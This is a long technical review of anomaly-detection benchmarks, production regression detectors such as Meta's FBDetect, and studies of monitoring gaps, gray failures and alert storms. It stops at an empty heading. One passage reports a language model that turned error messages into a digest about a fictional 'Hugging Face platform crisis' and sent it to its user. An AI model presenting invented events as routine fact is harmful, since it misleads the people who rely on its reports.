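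TSB-AD still has some of the old problems. About 5% of the readings in its evaluation series are anomalous, far more than in a healthy service. *Tiny but Trusted* (2026), which tested a detector on part of the benchmark, reports that two of the series average 839 separate anomalies in 10,000 readings. When Liu and Paparrizos split multi-metric recordings into single series, they kept those on which at least one existing detector did well. This helps remove bad labels but may also remove faults that current methods can't find.

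Si, Li and colleagues (2024) designed the scoring in *TimeSeriesBench* for people who run software. They treat each incident as a single event that one alert is enough to detect, and weight it by ln(k + e), where k is its length in readings and e is about 2.718. A fault lasting 100 readings then counts about 3.5 times as much as a fault lasting one reading, instead of 100 times. They can also require detection within a set number of readings. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) instead reduces the credit gradually as the delay grows.

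Another repair, PA%K, applies point adjustment only if the detector flags more than K% of a segment. This keeps random guessing from scoring well, but it also penalizes a detector that sends one correct alert at the start of an outage and then stops. Researchers have not settled on one measure, and *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* proposed another in November 2026.

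### How simple and deep methods rank

Liu and Paparrizos compared 40 detectors on TSB-AD. Sub-PCA came first on series with one metric. On series with several metrics, a small convolutional network (which applies the same short filters all along the series) beat PCA and OmniAnomaly, another neural network, to first place.

Park and Kang repeated the comparison in 2026 with newer methods, including their own. These are some of their VUS-PR scores:

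| Detector | Type | Parameters | Single series | Several metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaAno | Small convolutional network | 0.3 million | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| KAN-AD | Small neural network | Under 0.1 million | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sub-PCA / PCA | Classical statistics | – | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| MOMENT, fine-tuned | Pretrained model | 110 million | 0.39 | – |
| DeepAnT | Small convolutional network | Under 0.1 million | 0.34 | 0.31 |
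| TimesFM | Pretrained model | 204 million | 0.30 | – |
| PatchTST | Transformer | 7 million | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| CATCH | Transformer | 211 million | – | 0.30 |
| Anomaly Transformer | Transformer | 5 million | 0.12 | 0.12 |

(A transformer is the type of network behind most language models. It can relate each reading to every other one in a long window.)

Model size does not explain the ranking. The two leading networks on multi-metric data are tiny, and Sub-PCA, an old, very simple method, beats every detector except PaAno on single series. Park and Kang suggest that anomalies mostly disturb short-range patterns, which transformers can dilute by drawing on too wide a stretch of the data. PaAno's developers ran the tests that show it leading, although they tuned its competitors in the same way.

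The Anomaly Transformer's results depend heavily on the scoring rule. Its adjusted F1 on the water-treatment data was 0.941. In Park and Kang's tests on single series, its AUC-ROC, the probability that an anomalous reading scores higher than a normal one, was 0.50, no better than random guessing.

*TAB* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) separately compared detectors on 1,635 single series and 29 multi-metric datasets. Classical methods such as k-means clustering did best on single series, while classical and deep methods shared the lead on multi-metric data. Pretrained models did relatively poorly. CATCH was among the best multi-metric detectors in *TAB* but joint eighth in Park and Kang's tests, so rankings depend on the benchmark. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) notes that several surveys agree that no single detector works best everywhere.

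Some of these tests are also easier than live monitoring. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026), which uses TSB-AD, scales each series by the mean and standard deviation of the whole recording, including readings a live detector would not yet have.

### The case for deep methods

Liu and Paparrizos argue that multi-metric data often need a more flexible model than classical statistics can provide. Their own results give this some support, with neural networks taking three of the top four places on such data. Park and Kang's results support it more strongly, because two small networks clearly beat PCA on multi-metric data. These results are a good argument for learning the relationships between metrics, but not for using a very large network.

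Deep methods may also suit certain kinds of anomaly. In Liu and Paparrizos's tests, the pretrained models TimesFM and Chronos ranked first and third on isolated anomalous readings, while classical methods led on longer anomalies. Qiu and colleagues found a similar split. MOMENT's training data included anomaly-detection datasets, so the model may have been trained on some of the test series.

Si and colleagues argue on more practical grounds that one network covering every metric, including new ones, could be worth having even if it were slightly less accurate. A company with tens of thousands of metrics can't easily maintain a separate model for each, and new services are especially likely to fail while they have almost no history to learn from. In the paper's tests, however, general time-series models still struggled to beat purpose-built detectors.

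The benchmarks may hide some of the value of deep methods. Sarfraz and colleagues found that all the methods they tested tended to detect and miss the same anomalies, and concluded that current datasets are in some sense both too easy and too hard. A better model has little chance to score noticeably higher on such data. Wu and Keogh acknowledged that deep learning might prove competitive, but they knew of no paper with strong, reproducible evidence that it outperformed much simpler methods.

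### What a sound benchmark leaves out

VUS-PR is designed to avoid choosing a threshold by combining all of them, but an operator has to choose one. Correia, Goos and colleagues (2024), in *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, warn that the way most studies choose a threshold ignores real-world conditions. Picking the threshold with the best F1 on test data requires labels, which operators don't have for future data.

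Benchmark precision also doesn't carry over to a service where faults are rare, because of the base-rate problem. A detector that flags 90% of anomalous readings and 1% of normal ones has 83% precision if 5% of readings are anomalous, as in TSB-AD, but 4% if faults occupy 20 minutes of a 30-day month.

Labels usually mark unusual events, such as Thanksgiving in the taxi data, whether or not they need action. By design, TSB-AD uses anomalies that a detector can identify from the readings alone, without a calendar or a list of recent deployments.

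Nor do the standard scores include the cost of a page. F1 treats one false alarm and one missed anomaly as equally bad, but a page is worth sending only if

probability of a real fault × loss that the page would prevent > cost of the interruption

If a prompt response to an outage prevents 50 times as much harm as waking someone causes, a 2% chance of an outage justifies the page. For a minor fault where it prevents only twice as much harm, the chance has to exceed 50%. The same detector may therefore need different thresholds for different services, or for day and night. Anomaly scores aren't probabilities, so operators need a record of how often past alerts with similar scores turned out to be real faults.

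## Detection systems in production at large technology firms

Several large companies have described the detectors they run on live services. The most detailed account is of FBDetect, Meta's system for finding performance regressions, which are changes to code or settings that make software slower or more expensive to run. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains each stage of the system and how many false alarms it removes.

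Most of the figures Meta reports come from FrontFaaS, its platform for running PHP code. FrontFaaS uses more than half a million servers, and developers make thousands of changes to its code every working day. At this scale, a regression that adds 0.005% to processor use wastes about 25 servers. The median processor regression that Meta finds is 0.048%, which is far too small to see in a plot of the raw data.

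### Why single subroutines are easier to monitor

A program consists of many subroutines, pieces of code that each do part of the work. FBDetect uses sampling to estimate each subroutine's share of CPU time. Software on each server records at intervals which subroutines are running, and if a subroutine appears in 8 of 100 samples, FBDetect estimates that it uses 8% of the CPU time.

Measuring a subroutine separately leaves out the noise from the rest of the program. The smallest change that a test can detect is proportional to

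√(σ²/n)

where σ² is the variance of the readings and n is their number. In one of Yoon and colleagues' simulations, a server's processor use averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A rise of 0.005 points is 1/2,000 of that standard deviation. It takes 2,000², or four million, readings just to reduce the noise in the average to the size of the rise.

Suppose the program consists of 1,000 equal, independent subroutines. Each has a thousandth of the variance, so its standard deviation is about 0.32 points. If the whole rise comes from one subroutine, 4,000 readings of it give the same result.

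Real subroutines are neither equal nor independent, but Yoon and colleagues report that their methods reduce the variance by a factor of 100 to 10,000. *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which a code change added 0.008% to total processor use. The subroutine responsible had previously used 0.005%, so its own processor use more than doubled.

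The formula assumes that nothing else disturbs the readings. In practice, server failures, maintenance, load spikes and gradual software releases can shift a metric for seconds to hours. Collecting more samples doesn't remove these disturbances, and much of FBDetect's filtering deals with them.

### From change point to report

FBDetect divides recent data into three windows. For small regressions on FrontFaaS, it uses a ten-day historical window as the baseline. It looks for changes in the four-hour analysis window that follows, then uses a six-hour extended window after that to check whether they last. It repeats the scan every two hours.

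FBDetect looks for a change point by alternating between CUSUM, which locates a shift in the mean of the stored data, and expectation maximisation, which refines the estimate. It repeats these steps until it settles on the most likely change point or runs out of computing time. A likelihood-ratio test then checks whether two means fit the data better than one, at a significance level of 1%. At that level, one scan of Meta's 800,000 series would produce about 8,000 false alarms even if nothing had changed.

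The next step is a persistence test, which Meta calls the "went-away detector". Its developers got it right on the third attempt. The first version looked for an opposite change after the rise, but it could discard a real regression that was followed by a brief dip. The second checked whether the metric was falling back towards its historical level. It failed whenever the historical data used for comparison contained a spike, because a real regression looked normal beside the spike.

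The current version sorts readings into 20 ranges and ignores any range that contains less than 3% of them, so a short spike no longer distorts the baseline. A change passes if most of the later readings fall in ranges that the metric seldom reached before. It also passes if the rise is large by historical standards, the trend persists and the last few readings haven't returned to normal.

The seasonality filter then checks whether the series has a regular cycle. If it does, the filter subtracts the cycle using STL, the decomposition method described earlier. It then divides the remaining difference between the medians before and after the change by the standard deviation of the remainder, and discards the change if the result is too small. STL comes late in this sequence because its smoothing blurs sudden changes. FBDetect has a separate search for gradual regressions, which runs STL first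 and then compares the trend at the beginning and end of the period.

One slow subroutine makes every subroutine that calls it look slower too, so FBDetect has to group reports that share a cause. A fast first pass uses a self-organising map, a neural network that places similar items close together. This pass compares features such as the shape of the data, the subroutines' names and the recent code changes that might be responsible. FBDetect keeps one report from each group, giving most weight to the size of the increase in resource use. A slower pass later compares the remaining reports with earlier ones and can merge reports about different kinds of metric, such as a rise in processor use and a fall in throughput.

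Between these passes, FBDetect checks for cost shifts. If a developer moves code from subroutine A to subroutine B, B uses more processor time even though the program does no more work. FBDetect therefore adds up the processor time of related subroutines, such as those that the same code change modified, and drops the report if the total has barely changed. The group cannot be too large, because the ordinary daily variation of a group that uses 20% of the processor time could hide a regression of 0.005%.

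Finally, FBDetect ranks recent changes by how well they explain the regression. Suppose subroutine B's share of samples rises from 9% to 14%, and a recent code change modified subroutines A and E. The share of samples that contain B together with A or E rises from 7% to 11%. The code change can therefore account for four of the five percentage points, or 80% of the regression. The ranking also depends on whether the change's description resembles that of the regression, and whether other metrics moved at the same time.

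### One month on FrontFaaS

Wang and colleagues give the number of sudden changes left after each stage in one month:

| Stage | Changes left | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Change-point test | 3,960,000 | – |
| Persistence test | 10,850 | 99.7% |
| Seasonality filter | 8,460 | 22% |
| Minimum size | 5,150 | 39% |
| Merging repeats from overlapping windows | 4,600 | 11% |
| Fast grouping | 1,120 | 76% |
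| Cost-shift check | 650 | 42% |
| Slow grouping | 210 | 68% |

The change-point test alone produced about 92 candidates a minute, or roughly 132,000 a day. The persistence test reduced these to about 360 a day, and the later stages left seven. The persistence test removed nearly as large a share of candidates on Meta's platform for Python code (98.8%) and in its advertising services (97.9%). The grouping stages mostly remove duplicates, which can include repeat reports of real regressions.

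The search for gradual regressions added 12 reports, for a total of 222, although the text of both papers gives 217. Tens of thousands of developers work on FrontFaaS, so each receives a report about once every four years on average.

FBDetect suggested causes for 75 of the 217 reports, and developers confirmed that its top three suggestions included the right one in 71 cases. The developers found only six more causes on their own. Yoon and colleagues also examined 61 real regressions from other periods for which FBDetect had not identified the cause. Of these, 28 had no clear single cause, usually because a new feature involved many code changes and naturally used more resources.

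### Reports without a clear verdict

Developers explicitly classified only 70 of the 217 reports, 49 as real regressions and 21 as false alarms, which gives a precision of 70%. Fifteen of the false alarms were cost shifts that the check had missed, and only one was a temporary spike.

Developers marked another 123 reports as resolved and left 24 without action. A resolved report may or may not have been a real regression. Wang and colleagues explain that if a regression disappears, the system eventually closes the report as resolved, even if a developer fixed the problem without recording it. For 24 of the resolved reports, developers had confirmed the cause that FBDetect suggested, so these were probably real. Others matched regressions that a separate testing tool had recorded. Some disappeared with no sign of a repair and may have been disturbances that outlasted the extended window.

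Precision across all 217 reports could be anywhere from 23%, if all the unclassified reports were false, to 90%, if they were all real. Counting the 24 reports with confirmed causes as real raises the lower figure to 34%.

Meta later classified 1,278 reports awaiting review, using some fixed rules and a language model that read developers' comments on each report. This process labelled 190 reports as fixed, 62 as cost shifts and 109 as "will not fix", a category that includes expected increases. It labelled another 516 as resolved and left 379 for review, so 70% of the reports still had no clear verdict.

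Missed regressions are even harder to count. If FBDetect misses a very small regression, developers probably won't notice it either, so the true miss rate is unknown. FrontFaaS had four recorded performance incidents in 2023, and FBDetect missed none that it was set up to catch, although developers failed to act in time on two of its reports. Across all of Meta's services, Yoon and colleagues found one incident in three years caused by a missed detection. The cost-shift check had wrongly discarded a regression, and a large service returned errors for 0.015% of requests.

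### The comparison with Yahoo's EGADS

Yoon and colleagues compared FBDetect with EGADS, a collection of anomaly-detection algorithms that Yahoo built to monitor millions of series. Their test data included about 35,000 series in which FBDetect had reported nothing and 107 in which it had reported a regression. Manual checks confirmed 76 of those regressions and rejected the other 31.

One evaluation of three EGADS algorithms set a maximum false-positive rate of about 2%, because above that, more than 90% of the reports that developers investigated would be false. Only one algorithm, adaptive kernel density, could stay within the limit, and it then missed 84% of the true regressions. At the limit, it would find about 12 real regressions and raise some 700 false alarms. Thresholds high enough to ignore temporary disturbances also ignored small regressions, while lower thresholds flagged many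 of the disturbances.

The test favours FBDetect because all 76 true regressions came from its own reports, so it could not have missed any of them. Yoon and colleagues assume that its miss rate is zero. If EGADS had found a real regression that FBDetect missed, the test would have counted it as a false alarm. The result is good evidence that EGADS can't find most of what FBDetect finds without too many false alarms, but it doesn't show how much FBDetect misses.

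### Accuracy at the cost of delay

FBDetect's windows depend on the size of the regression and the amount of data available:

| Service | Smallest regression | Time between scans | Analysis window | Extended window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontFaaS, large regressions | 3% | 30 minutes | 3 hours | None |
| FrontFaaS, small regressions | 0.005% | 2 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours |
| Invoicer, a billing service | 0.5% | 12 hours | 1 day | 1 day |
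| Advertising, long-window setting | 0.1% | 1 day | 9 days | None |

The extended window covers the most recent data, so a small regression on FrontFaaS is at least six hours old before FBDetect can report it. Invoicer runs on only 16 servers, so FBDetect needs much longer windows there than on FrontFaaS to detect a regression 100 times as large, even though it samples each server 60 times as often.

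The delay does little harm for this kind of fault. A 0.005% regression on FrontFaaS wastes the capacity of about 25 servers for twelve hours before it is reported, whereas an undetected one could waste it for months. Yoon and colleagues think a longer extended window might remove more reports of regressions that go away without a repair, but it would also delay every real report.

### Detectors at Etsy, Twitter, Microsoft and Bloomberg

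In 2013, the online marketplace Etsy released Skyline, an anomaly detector that displayed unusual metrics on a web page for engineers to look through. Etsy had more than 250,000 metrics, far too many for its 150 engineers to watch. *Introducing Kale*, Etsy's announcement of the software, describes a policy to "err on the side of noise", on the grounds that scrolling past a few false alarms is easy.

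Two years later, in *Signatures, Patterns & Trends*, a talk about Etsy's experience, Clegg (2015) called false alarms inevitable with that many metrics. Requiring a majority of several statistical tests to agree helped only a little, as did silencing repeated alerts. Skyline also focused too much on single extreme values, an approach that can miss a daily cycle that suddenly vanishes or a metric that behaves differently within its usual range. Clegg added that even when such a change is genuine, it usually isn't a problem. Clegg suggested alerting only on anomalies in business and user metrics and using the others for diagnosis, much as Google recommends paging on symptoms.

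By then Etsy had stopped maintaining Skyline. *A brief history*, part of the documentation for a later version of Skyline by other developers, dates this to 2014 and adds that Etsy had not found a "one size fits all" approach very useful. *Skyline*, an entry in the Ecosyste.ms index of open-source software, lists the original as archived.

Twitter's engineers first tried 3σ limits and moving averages. Hochenbaum, Vallis and Kejariwal (2017), in *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning*, found that 3σ limits missed anomalies within the daily cycle and that moving averages smoothed most of them away. Their detector uses STL, a seasonal decomposition method, to remove the cycle. It then tests the most extreme remaining value, removes it and tests the next, up to a set number of values.

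One version replaces the mean and standard deviation with the median and the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the readings from their median. Outliers distort these measures much less. For example, in the readings 10, 11, 12, 13 and 100, the last is only 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, because it inflates both. The median is 12 and the median absolute deviation is 1. Multiplying this deviation by 1.48, the usual conversion for normal data, gives an estimated standard deviation of 1.48, which puts 100 about 59 standard deviations above the median.

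Twitter ran this detector daily on production data when Hochenbaum and colleagues wrote their paper. The public code has had no updates since August 2019 and is now archived, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Anomaly Detection with R*. Twitter may still have kept using the detector internally.

Microsoft designed its service for faster detection, with new readings as often as once a minute. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Time-Series Anomaly Detection Service at Microsoft*, adapted a method for finding the part of an image that stands out, called spectral residual:

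1. Convert a stretch of readings into a set of frequencies.
2. Take the logarithm of each frequency's strength and subtract the average for neighbouring frequencies.
3. Convert the result back into a series, in which unusual readings stand out more clearly.
4. Flag a reading if its value in the new series is far above the recent average.

The method works best when the reading being tested is in the middle of the window, but a live detector has to test the newest reading, so the software adds a few estimated future readings after it. Another version replaces the fixed threshold in the last step with a neural network trained on artificial anomalies.

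More than 200 Microsoft product teams used the company's anomaly detection service, on over 4 million time series. The service combined related anomalies into one incident report before notifying anyone. Microsoft also sold a related product, Azure Anomaly Detector, but closed it to new users in September 2023 and scheduled it for retirement on 1 October 2026, along with another monitoring product, Azure Metrics Advisor. In *Create and Anomaly Detector resource*, Microsoft directs existing users to an open-source version or to another product that includes it. Companies withdraw products for many reasons, so the retirement is weak evidence against the detection method.

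Bloomberg, which supplies financial data, uses change-point detection to identify when the performance of its market-data system changes. Cirella and Velan (2025), in *Stopping Performance Regression via Changepoint Detection*, list "expected" change points, such as the opening and closing of markets, among the main challenges. A persistence test alone can't filter these out, because the regular trading day in New York lasts six and a half hours and a change at the opening could outlast FBDetect's six-hour extended window. The detector must also account for the daily cycle or the market's calendar.

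### What lasted, and why it is too slow for runaway activity

FBDetect is the clearest example of a detection system that has lasted in production. It had been in use for seven years by 2024, and Meta (2026) reports that it catches thousands of regressions a week. An AI agent can now draft a fix and send it to the developer whose change caused the regression.

Meta has also extended FBDetect to the training of machine-learning models, where measuring subroutines often fails to reveal the cause of a regression. FBDetect instead passes a list of suspect code changes to a testing system, which narrows the list by repeatedly splitting it. Wang and colleagues describe a case with 11,769 suspects, in which 25 tests found the cause in four and a half hours.

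FBDetect and Skyline differ mainly in what they report. Skyline flagged any metric that looked unusual, and engineers had to work out whether it mattered. FBDetect reports lasting increases in resource use, filters out several known kinds of false alarm and often identifies the code change responsible. Like Microsoft's service, it also groups related changes before a person sees them. These features probably helped FBDetect stay in use, but the comparison covers only a few systems and relies mostly on their developers' own descriptions.

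FBDetect's persistence test would be a serious drawback for detecting runaway activity. Even its fastest scans on FrontFaaS are 30 minutes apart, long enough for the activity in the first section's example to grow 64-fold. Simply shortening the wait would let more temporary disturbances through, and there can be many of them, since FrontFaaS produces 92 candidates a minute.

A higher threshold is a better way to limit false alarms in this case, because runaway activity soon becomes large. Activity that starts at 1% of a service's normal load and doubles every five minutes reaches 3% after about eight minutes and 100% after about 33. A detector that checks total load every minute could ignore small changes and still raise an alarm early in that growth. Grouping and root-cause ranking would still be useful, but they should run after the first alarm so they don't delay it.

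## Which incidents monitors miss, and how late they are found

The detectors described so far can find faults only in data that a service records and that someone has configured them to monitor. Studies of real incidents suggest that this limit matters more than the quality of the statistical test. In the largest study, most missed faults had no suitable alert or no suitable data.

### A year of missed incidents at Microsoft

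*Detection Is Better Than Cure* (Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues, 2023) studied incidents from 2022 at more than 300 Microsoft services. It counts an incident as missed if no monitor (an automated alert rule) caught its early symptoms and a customer, an engineer or another monitor reported it only after significant harm.

To find out why, they examined repair items, the tasks that teams set themselves after an incident. A keyword search found 973 items that were about monitoring, had a postmortem (a written review of the incident) and ended in a finished code change. An algorithm picked 200 varied items, which the researchers labelled by hand. The language model GPT-3.5 labelled the other 773, but in a test it had matched the hand labels only 73% of the time, so the researchers checked 400 of its labels by hand and left out the rest. After they dropped 21 unclear items, 579 remained.

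| Cause | Example | Share of repair items | Share that led to an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | Nothing warns that a security certificate has expired | 40% | 26% |
| Missing or unsuitable data | A queue reports its length but not the age of its messages | 18% | 20% |
| Wrong alert logic | The alert needs 10,000 server errors in 15 minutes when 5,000 would be right | 13% | 41% |
| Coverage too narrow or coarse | One monitor covers all web requests, so it can hide a failure of one type | 10% | 35% |
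| Documentation and other causes | The alert doesn't explain what it means or what to do | 6% | 43% |
| Faulty monitor | The monitor still reads an old version of a metric | 6% | 27% |

The queue is hypothetical. The remaining 6% of items did not concern monitoring. About 27% of the incidents led to outages.

"No monitor" means that the data existed but nobody had written an alert for it. In one case, a service lost its connection to a database, and there was no monitor for failed connections. Reviewers recommended adding one. Later, a second service, which shared more than 40% of the first one's dependencies, had database timeouts, and a person again had to detect the problem.

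About 29% of the monitors that teams added were general health checks, such as checks of availability or response time. A company can supply these by default. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta gives every new service a standard set covering processor use, memory, crashes and errors, and that most owners never change it. Defaults help less with the 45% of added monitors that covered behaviour specific to one service.

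Wrong alert logic was more likely than a missing monitor to lead to an outage, but missing monitors were so common that they accounted for about twice as many outages. In some of the documentation cases, a warning fired but the engineer didn't know how to handle it.

### How monitors can raise 97% of incidents and still miss many

In the same year, monitors raised 96.7% of all incidents at these services. That figure covers every severity level and appears to include incidents that no engineer investigated. The missed cases come from incidents with postmortems, and teams often write postmortems only for severe incidents.

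Suppose a company records 1,000 incidents. Monitors raise 967 of them, 900 minor and 67 serious, and people report the other 33, all serious. Monitors raised about 97% of all incidents, but people found a third of the 100 serious ones. A noisy monitor can also increase the percentage without finding anything useful. An incident that a monitor raises only after serious harm counts as a success in the 96.7% figure but as a miss in the study of repairs.

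The shares in the table also depend on which repair items the study counted. Its labels describe what teams fixed, and it left out unfinished repairs. Adding an alert to an existing metric can be quick, while recording new data often takes substantial code changes, so the study may understate how often data was missing. It also left out faults that nobody knew how to monitor, since these produced no repair.

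*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022), by Ghosh and colleagues, avoids part of this problem. It covers 152 severe incidents at Microsoft Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, whether or not they led to a monitoring repair. In a talk with the same title, Satarin (2023) lists what happened at the detection stage:

| Detection | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Did not fail | 52.0% |
| Faulty monitor | 10.5% |
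| No monitor | 8.6% |
| Missing data | 8.6% |
| Monitoring cannot currently detect it | 4.6% |
| External effect | 4.0% |
| Unclear | 11.8% |

Missing monitors make up about a quarter of the detection failures with a known cause, compared with 40% of Microsoft's repair items. The two studies define their categories differently, but the gap suggests that looking only at completed repairs overstates the share of failures due to missing monitors.

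Incidents caused by code bugs or failures in other services took significantly longer to detect than other incidents. Code bugs caused about 70% of the Teams incidents without a monitor (roughly nine of 13), and failed dependencies caused 42% of those that monitoring could not detect (roughly three of seven). Both percentages are based on very few cases. The study also excluded about 35% of incidents because their postmortems were incomplete.

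### AI services rely more on people to find faults

At Microsoft's generative-AI services, people rather than monitors found 38.3% of incidents between June 2020 and February 2024, compared with 13.7% at its other cloud services. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, partly attribute the higher share to the immaturity of the AI services, 46% of which were still in development or preview. Teams had also adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service.

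Lowering the thresholds would be a poor remedy, because the AI services' monitors already had a false-alarm rate of 11.0%, compared with 3.8% elsewhere. A monitor that both misses more faults and raises more false alarms probably needs better data or a better rule.

In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) studied 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models. Automated alerts came before customer reports in 115 of them, or 74%. The gaps they describe include thresholds that were too permissive and endpoints (the addresses customers send requests to) with too little traffic for a fault to show up quickly.

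### How much later people find faults

In Ganatra and colleagues' data, customers took on average about 10.7 times as long as monitors to report an incident, and engineers took about ten times as long. These averages exclude the most extreme 10% of cases. About a tenth of customer-reported incidents took more than 46 times the monitors' average. If monitors took five minutes on average, customers would average about 54 minutes, and about a tenth of their reports would take more than 3 hours and 50 minutes.

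A new monitor wouldn't necessarily make detection ten times faster, though. People tend to report the faults that monitors missed, and these may be harder to detect by any method.

New Relic, which sells monitoring software, estimates that a high-impact outage costs a business about $31,000 a minute on average (cited in Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*). At that rate, the extra 49 minutes in the example would cost about $1.5 million.

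Microsoft's researchers publish ratios instead of actual detection times, but Ranganathan and colleagues give the time from the start of an incident to its mitigation, which includes detection. A quarter of their incidents took longer than about 32 hours in April 2025 and about 49 hours in May.

Company records may also leave out failures that users noticed. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) compared official reports from GitHub and Amazon's cloud service with reports from users and found little overlap. Only two of the four major issues Amazon reported matched user reports. Operators and users may define failure differently, but a study based on one set of records would miss many of the failures in the other.

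### Partial failures that pass health checks

A gray failure is a partial failure that some parts of a system can detect and others can't. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of a server with one faulty processor core. The server answers network probes and passes its health check, but the application that depends on it is extremely slow. The health check requires only a simple reply, which is much easier than the server's normal work.

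Averages can hide a failure confined to one server. Suppose 200 servers share traffic equally, and one fails 40% of its requests while the others fail none. The overall error rate is 0.2%, well below a 1% alert threshold, yet a user whose requests all go to that server sees 40% of them fail. Measuring each server separately would reveal the fault, but it replaces one metric with 200, which creates a multiple comparisons problem.

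Sometimes the fault doesn't appear in the measurements. *SpraySense* (2026), which detects gray failures in networks, notes that a switch's own packet counters may not record them. When they don't, a more sensitive test of those counters wouldn't detect the failure either.

AI systems can fail by returning a bad answer with a success code. Invalid output accounted for 14.5% of the severe generative-AI incidents that Chen and colleagues classified, and users often had to report it. One possible cause is a faulty graphics processor that makes a model produce gibberish. *MeshHeal* (2026) describes a similar failure in networks of AI agents, where a degraded agent still communicates and sends correctly formatted replies but gets worse at some tasks. Other agents can detect this only from the quality of its work.

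A language model can also turn an error into something that looks like normal output. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system in which error messages ended up in a store of notes. A model meant to find themes in the notes wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest without triggering an alarm.

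Wu documents 22 incidents in this system over eight weeks. Most of the faults went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading the output found about 70% of them. The study included only failures that the automated checks missed at first, so it can't show how often such checks fail. It also covered only one small system with a single human operator.

### When the monitoring fails too

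A fault can block the data that would have revealed it. If a network failure cuts off ten broken servers, their error counts stop arriving, and an error rate calculated from the remaining servers looks healthy. This is why Google's Borgmon recorded whether each server had replied.

Alarms can depend on the system they monitor. In October 2021, a faulty network change made all of Meta's services unreachable for six hours, as KL and colleagues recount. An alarm sent over the same network could not have reached anyone.

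Wu's system lost its monitoring in several ways:

- The gateway that carried its messages failed for nine hours. A quiet-hours filter blocked the alerts, another check recorded a warning without notifying anyone, and a restart script reported success without testing whether the gateway worked.
- A monitoring program crashed and stayed down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it.
- For months, 67 checks ran an empty piece of code and therefore always passed.
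- Backups failed for 60 days. The operating system had also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned nothing, and the software recorded this as normal.

One remedy is a heartbeat, a regular signal that shows the monitor is still running. An independent program raises an alarm when the signal stops, using a channel that doesn't depend on the monitored system. Operators can also cause a fault on purpose to see whether the right alarm fires. Wu found the 67 empty checks when one such test didn't set off an alarm.

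### What a better statistical test could have caught

According to the finer labels in Microsoft's repair data, 19% of the repairs to alert logic changed a threshold and 7% changed the time window. Together, these are only about 3% of all repair items, or about 5% with the repairs that extended the logic to cover something it had overlooked. Most of the other logic repairs corrected programming mistakes, changed the severity of an alert or changed which data it used.

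A detector that monitored every metric automatically might have caught more incidents, because the necessary data already existed in the 40% of cases with no monitor and in some of the 10% with poor coverage. But monitoring thousands more metrics would multiply the false alarms, and change detection does not suit some faults. For example, a certificate does not affect any error rate until it expires, so a simple rule that checks the expiry date works better.

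Some faults left no trace in the existing data, probably including many of the 18% with missing or unsuitable data, so no test of that data could have caught them. A better test also would not help a monitor that reads the wrong version of a metric.

Better comparisons can help detect faults in new code, which took a long time to find at Teams. Meta installs each change on a few servers first and compares them with unchanged servers, so daily cycles and traffic surges affect both groups alike. It also runs the checks of other services that the change might harm. A year of improvements to these checks cut their false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. That drop doesn't show whether the checks caught more faults, because loosening a check also reduces false alarms.

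Microsoft's *Intelligent monitoring* describes a model that recommends monitors to engineers based on a service's properties and dependencies. Its precision was 95% for service-level monitors but only 28% for dependency monitors and 14% for certificate monitors, so engineers would have to sort through many unsuitable suggestions.

Such a model learns from existing monitors, so it is unlikely to suggest one for a kind of failure that nobody has considered. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand could not have fully caught any of them, and that 12 involved something no check had been designed to cover. Checks added afterwards would at least partly guard against a repeat of 13 of the 15 incidents.

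## Alert storms and the grouping of related alerts

Operators can miss a monitor's report of a fault among thousands of other alerts. An alert storm is a burst of alerts, often from a single cause, that is too large for people to read in time. In industrial plants, this is called an alarm flood. Software can group the alerts in a storm into a few notifications, much as FBDetect groups regressions, but it can also merge alerts from two separate faults or filter out an important alert.

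### How one fault sets off thousands of alerts

Storms occur because services depend on one another and each team sets up alerts for its own service. *Knowledge-aware Alert Aggregation in Large-scale Cloud Systems* (Kuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a failure at a large cloud provider that began when the voltage in one solid-state drive fell too low. Reads and writes stalled, which triggered alerts about the process that managed the drive, then its storage node, and then the whole storage cluster. Finally, an application reported fewer successful connections to a database, an alert that by itself would have given an engineer little reason to suspect a drive.

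The number of alerts multiplies as a failure spreads to dependent services. Suppose 40 services depend on a database that fails, each service runs on 25 servers, and three rules on each server detect the problem. Those rules will send 3,000 alerts. All of them are correct, so a more accurate detector wouldn't reduce the number.

In some storms, alerts arrive slowly. *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems* (2022) counts more than 100 alerts an hour from one region as a storm, and describes one at Huawei Cloud that produced 2,751 alerts in five hours, or about nine a minute.

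A storm at Alibaba Cloud developed much faster. Half of the cables connecting a data centre to the internet failed at once, and more than 10,000 alerts arrived within minutes. As Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025) recount in *SkyNet*, operators first noticed that several devices were losing packets (small units of data). They followed standard procedure by isolating those devices, which didn't help. Next they suspected damaged cables, which would have needed a repair technician. They had to inspect each device before they worked out that congestion was causing the losses, which suggested that some cables still worked. They then limited the bandwidth of some services and moved others out of the data centre. The whole process took several hours. A monitor had reported the congestion at the start, but the other alerts hid it.

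Using fewer monitoring tools would make alert storms smaller but leave more faults undetected. At Alibaba, individual tools detect between 3% and 84% of network failures.

### How SkyNet groups alerts

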